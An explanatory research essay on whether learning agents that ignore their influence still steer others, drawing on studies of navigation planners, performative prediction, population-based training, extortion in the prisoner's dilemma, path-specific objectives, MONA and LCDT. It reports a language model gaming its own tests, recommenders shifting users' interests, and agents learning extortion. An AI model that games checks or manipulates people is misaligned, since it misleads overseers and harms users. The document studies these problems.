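Many crowd-navigation methods still give the planner a fixed forecast, according to *NavThinker* (2026), partly because linking prediction to planning can require a lot of computation. *JPPD* (2026) proposes a single model that generates the robot's path and everyone else's together. This helps when a person is equally likely to cross before or after the robot. Averaging those two forecasts may produce a path the person would never take, whereas each future the model generates pairs one of the crossings with a suitable path for the robot.

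Some researchers deliberately ignore how other agents would react. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) studies planners that either forecast other agents' motion or assume limits on it, without relying on those agents to help avoid a collision. Such a planner cannot wrongly count on others to yield, but it also cannot plan to use the gaps they would have opened.

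*INTERACT* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it helps a car's planner to forecast other traffic's reactions. The planner forecasts how other traffic would respond to each of five possible manoeuvres, such as an early or late lane change. It then refines each manoeuvre against the forecast for that manoeuvre and chooses the best. The forecast advances half a second at a time, and other vehicles respond only to what has already happened. This should help avoid the mistake in the pulling-out example, because the model can't treat the car's future move as evidence that others have already decided to slow down.

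The refinement step creates another risk of overconfidence, because the forecast reactions no longer apply if the plan drifts too far from the original manoeuvre. Distelzweig and colleagues therefore penalise plans for moving away from their starting point. On a set of hard scenarios, removing the penalty raised the car's progress score by 4 points on a 100-point scale but lowered its score for keeping a safe time gap by 6.3 points. On lane changes, that safety score fell by 6.7 points.

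They also compared three kinds of forecast within the same planner. These are the overall scores out of 100 in simulated traffic that reacts to the car:

| Forecast | Hard scenarios | Lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Responds to the car's plan** | 85.4 | 89.1 |
| **Learned, but ignores the car's plan** | 85.5 | 84.7 |
| **Everyone keeps their current velocity** | 84.1 | 85.3 |

Forecasting others' reactions to the car made almost no difference in the general set of hard scenarios, where the car often had little influence on what others did. It helped in lane changes, though only 30 scenarios tested these. With the learned forecast that ignored its plan, the car had no additional collisions in lane changes, but its progress along its route fell by about 6 points.

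## Whether leaving influence out of the objective removes steering

A car that ignores its effect on other drivers can still make them brake. Someone who hopes that a predictor won't steer others could mean any of three claims:

- The agent has no incentive to steer, because its objective gives no credit for changing what others learn.
- The agent's actions have no effect on what others do or learn.
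- Training never produces an agent that behaves as if it were steering.

A predictor maximises V₁(θ₁, θ₂) with θ₂ held constant. This removes only the incentive to influence its opponent's learning, and the predictor may still plan for the opponent's next moves. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a behaviour may still happen incidentally after the incentive for it is removed. An agent with no incentive to change people's preferences may still change them, because it has no incentive to preserve them either.

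### Actions and forecasts that change others

Every action provides data to any agent learning from it. A fictitious player adds each action it sees to its counts, whatever the reason for the action. Two naive learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma teach each other to defect without planning to.

A forecast can also change behaviour if others see it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a forecast performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts also change traffic.

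Let θ now stand for the parameters of a forecasting model, and D(θ) for the distribution of outcomes once people act on its forecasts. A forecaster can handle its influence in two ways:

- It can retrain repeatedly, each time choosing the θ with the lowest average error on data from D(θₜ), where θₜ is its previous model. This treats the data as fixed, as a predictor does.
- It can choose the θ with the lowest average error on D(θ) itself, which counts the effect of its own forecasts, as a shaper does. Perdomo and colleagues call this average error the performative risk.

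They show that when people adapt strategically to a published classifier, the model with the lowest performative risk is the Stackelberg solution.

One of their examples, with numbers filled in, shows how the two approaches differ. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening if the published forecast is 50%, and each extra percentage point in the forecast raises that chance by 0.2 points. A forecaster that publishes 60% finds that the event happens 62% of the time. It retrains and publishes 62%, which raises the chance to 62.4%. The process settles at 62.5%, where the forecast is correct, and the forecaster has made the event more likely without any incentive to do so.

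A forecaster that accounts for its influence would publish 66.7%, although the event would then happen only 63.3% of the time. This small exaggeration adds some error, but it also moves the event's probability further from 50%, which makes the event easier to predict. The forecaster's average squared error is 0.2333, slightly below the retrained forecaster's 0.2344.

Retraining doesn't always settle on a stable forecast. In another of their examples, the event never happens if the forecast is at least one half and always happens if it is lower. The retrained forecaster alternates between 1 and 0 and is wrong every time. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the error function is smooth and curved enough and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model.

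Even when retraining converges, the result may be poor. Suppose an event happens with the probability that the forecaster publishes. A forecast of 50% is then perfectly calibrated, so retraining doesn't change it, but its average squared error of 0.25 is the highest possible. Forecasts of 0% and 100% would have no error. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case where retraining converges to the model with the greatest performative risk, and *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a forecaster can meet a demanding standard of calibration while maximising that risk. Accuracy is also a poor sign of a forecaster's influence, since the forecaster with no error in the example above decides the outcome.

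### Training that rewards influence indirectly

Krueger and colleagues studied whether learners designed to ignore their influence would still learn to use it. In one of their tests, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action:

| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperated last round** | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Defected last round** | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. The agent's discount factor was zero, so its updates counted only the current reward and it should have learned to defect, as ordinary learners almost always did.

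The researchers then added population-based training, a common tuning method that trains several copies of an agent at once and periodically replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. An agent that keeps cooperating averages 0, while one that keeps defecting averages −0.5, so the replacement step tends to copy cooperators. With large populations, agents often learned to cooperate with their future selves, even though each agent's own learning rule was still short-sighted. More frequent replacement made this more common.

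Q-learning with a discount factor of zero failed the test even without an outer loop, and kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. A Q-learner mostly repeats whichever action it currently prefers, so when it cooperates, it has usually just cooperated, and when it defects, it has usually just defected. Its estimated value for cooperating therefore includes some of the benefit created by earlier cooperation. In the failed runs, this kept the estimated values of the two actions almost equal, so the learner didn't settle on defecting.

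Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service whose users become more interested in whatever topics it shows them. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders trained this way changed users' interests more than equally accurate ones trained without it.

One remedy was to rotate the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one learner's influence went to another. In the first test, this brought cooperation close to the level of ordinary learners, except in some small populations with very frequent replacement. It didn't work well in the news simulation.

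A developer could create the same problem by training many predictors against learning opponents and keeping those that get the highest rewards. This selection would favour any predictor whose behaviour happened to teach its opponents to act in ways that increased the predictor's reward.

### From best responses to extortion

In the experiments by Weis and colleagues, steering came from ordinary reward learning, with no outer loop. Their main training method looks much like a predictor. A network learns to predict the actions, observations and rewards in recorded games. Before each move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and favours actions with better simulated results. It then retrains the network on the enlarged record, treating the record as fixed data even though its own policy helped produce it.

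They tested how steering develops in stages, using a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each agent gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 points and the other loses 1.

1. They froze the network of the agent described earlier, which had trained only against random policies and learned to best-respond to its opponent during a game.
2. They trained a new agent against the frozen one, rewarding it only for its own points. The new agent learned extortion. It used the frozen agent's habit of adapting to draw it into cooperating on unfair terms, and earned about 0.9 points a round.
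3. They trained two of these extorters against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more during a game, and training then reinforced the change, so both became cooperative.

When Weis and colleagues trained agents from scratch against a mixture of random policies and other learning agents, these pressures acted together and the agents learned to cooperate. They ran the same experiments with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning method that doesn't simulate future rounds. The A2C agents also cooperated in the mixed population, and the A2C extorter earned more, about 1.25 points a round. But when two A2C extorters trained together, some pairs moved towards cooperation at first and later collapsed into mutual defection.

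Two changes to the mixed training made agents defect under both methods. In one, Weis and colleagues told each agent which fixed policy it was facing, or that it was facing another learner. Agents then didn't need to work out their opponent's policy during the game, so they didn't develop the adaptive habits that an extorter could exploit. In the other, the researchers trained agents only against another learner, which again gave the agents little reason to become adaptive.

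The first extorter met the formal definition of a predictor, because the frozen network's weights (θ₂) never changed. When an opponent learns during a game, an agent that plans over the whole game also plans what the opponent learns. The same would apply to an agent that plans over a long negotiation with a language model, because language models adapt to what they read without changing their weights.

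### Objectives that exclude more of the influence

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a stricter objective that excludes influence of this kind. It calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a good reward for and easy to manipulate, as a person's political beliefs might be. The agent then maximises only the part of its reward that doesn't depend on its own changes to the delicate part.

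One example is an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The path-specific agent evaluates each plan as if the person would stay on the path whatever it did, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. It responds to changes in the delicate part, here the person's position, but has no incentive to cause them.

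The same idea can apply to an opponent's learning. The agent would maximise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂(θ̄₁)), where θ̄₁ is a default policy and Δθ₂(θ̄₁) is the update the opponent would have made in response to it. The agent could prepare for that update but would not be rewarded for causing a different one. LookAhead, the method that anticipates an opponent's next update, does nearly the same thing, using the agent's current policy as the default. To cover learning within an episode, the designer would also have to mark the opponent's memory as delicate.

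This approach requires a lot from the designer:

- a causal diagram of how actions, the delicate part and rewards affect one another, along with a decision about what counts as delicate;
- a sensible default policy and usually a simulator, because experiments alone can't isolate these effects over more than one step;
- some way to observe the delicate part, which is difficult when it consists of beliefs;
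- reason to think the delicate part is stable, so that side effects the agent has no incentive to cause are unlikely to do harm.

The stability requirement did not hold in their own test, which used the news simulation from Krueger and colleagues. Path-specific training slowed the change in users' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but the interests still changed. Even a recommender that chose topics at random caused some change, because users came to like whatever they saw. An accurate recommender caused more because it kept showing them the same topics.

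A simpler approach is to shorten the agent's horizon to a single step. Such an agent would normally be poor at long tasks, so *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) adds a reward for how useful an overseer expects each action to be later on. The paper proves that the agent then has an incentive to influence its present situation and the overseer's approval, but not later states or rewards. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write trivially easy tests. With the one-step method, it earned less training reward but wrote programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests.

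The overseer must judge an action without seeing its results, because otherwise the incentive to plan ahead can return. The method also doesn't prevent manipulation within a single step, such as telling users what they want to hear. It may also reduce performance, because the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't recognise. As the population-based tests showed, an outer loop can reward long-term influence even when each learning step is short-sighted.

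In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a one-step agent would defect against tit-for-tat. An overseer who expected retaliation could fix this by approving of cooperation. The agent would then influence its opponent in the ways its overseer had thought of and accepted. Restricting influence to those ways is a narrower goal than eliminating it.

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposes the most drastic exclusion. When the agent chooses an action, it assumes that the action can't affect any other agent's decisions, or its own later ones. This assumption excludes influence on other agents' moves as well as on their learning. It is so restrictive that the agent wouldn't ask someone to open a door, because it would expect the request to make no difference. The safeguard also depends on the agent's world model labelling other agents correctly. If the model represents a person as a collection of mechanical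 parts, with no part marked as an agent, the agent may still plan to deceive that person.

### The case for a predictor

The main argument for leaving influence out of the objective is that doing so discourages many forms of manipulation without anyone having to list them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt note that it would be hard to specify which preferences a recommender should encourage in its users. It is easier to give the recommender no reason to change its users' preferences. A shaper's designer has to decide what the shaper should encourage in other agents, and several of the shapers described earlier left their opponents worse off than mutual defection would have.

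Critics can reply that influence may do harm even when the system has no incentive to exert it. The simulated users' interests, for example, changed even under random recommendations. The best defence of the predictor is that accidental influence is less likely to hit a person's weak points than influence that an optimiser has searched for. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt compare this to a puzzle box, which comes apart easily under the right pressure but survives random fumbling. They hypothesise that political beliefs may be fairly robust to accidental influence because people already meet influences from many directions. The case for a predictor is weaker where ordinary, well-meant behaviour can do lasting damage.

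### The case against a predictor

In the earlier games and experiments, a shaper could exploit a predictor even when the predictor's forecasts were accurate. A designer can respond by giving the agent a fixed rule, such as tit-for-tat or a refusal to accept lopsided deals. Opponents that learn will then find that they do better by treating the agent fairly, although the agent never plans to teach them this. The designer must do that planning instead, without knowing who the opponents will be.

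Predictors may also miss out on cooperation. Naive learners usually defect against each other. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) found that shapers in a population mixed with naive learners cooperated with one another, because each could put pressure on the other. The ability to steer was not enough by itself, since a population made up only of shapers stayed in mutual defection. The paper also found that LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few updates ahead, but tried to extort each other and earned little when they looked many updates ahead.

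The naive learners in such a mixture make cooperation possible, but the shapers extort them, which may leave them worse off, though not always. Meulemans and colleagues also tested a game in which two players harvest apples that grow faster when someone cleans a nearby river. Their shaper got naive learners to do more of the cleaning, yet the learners earned more than they did alongside agents trained with earlier methods, because there were more apples and the players attacked each other less.

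A designer could therefore allow steering but give the agent a goal that includes the other side's interests. The language-model shaper that earned most from mutual cooperation raised its opponent's reward. In a small game, the designer can write such a goal into the payoff table. With people, the designer would have to specify which changes to their beliefs and preferences are good for them, and leaving influence out of the objective was meant to avoid that problem.
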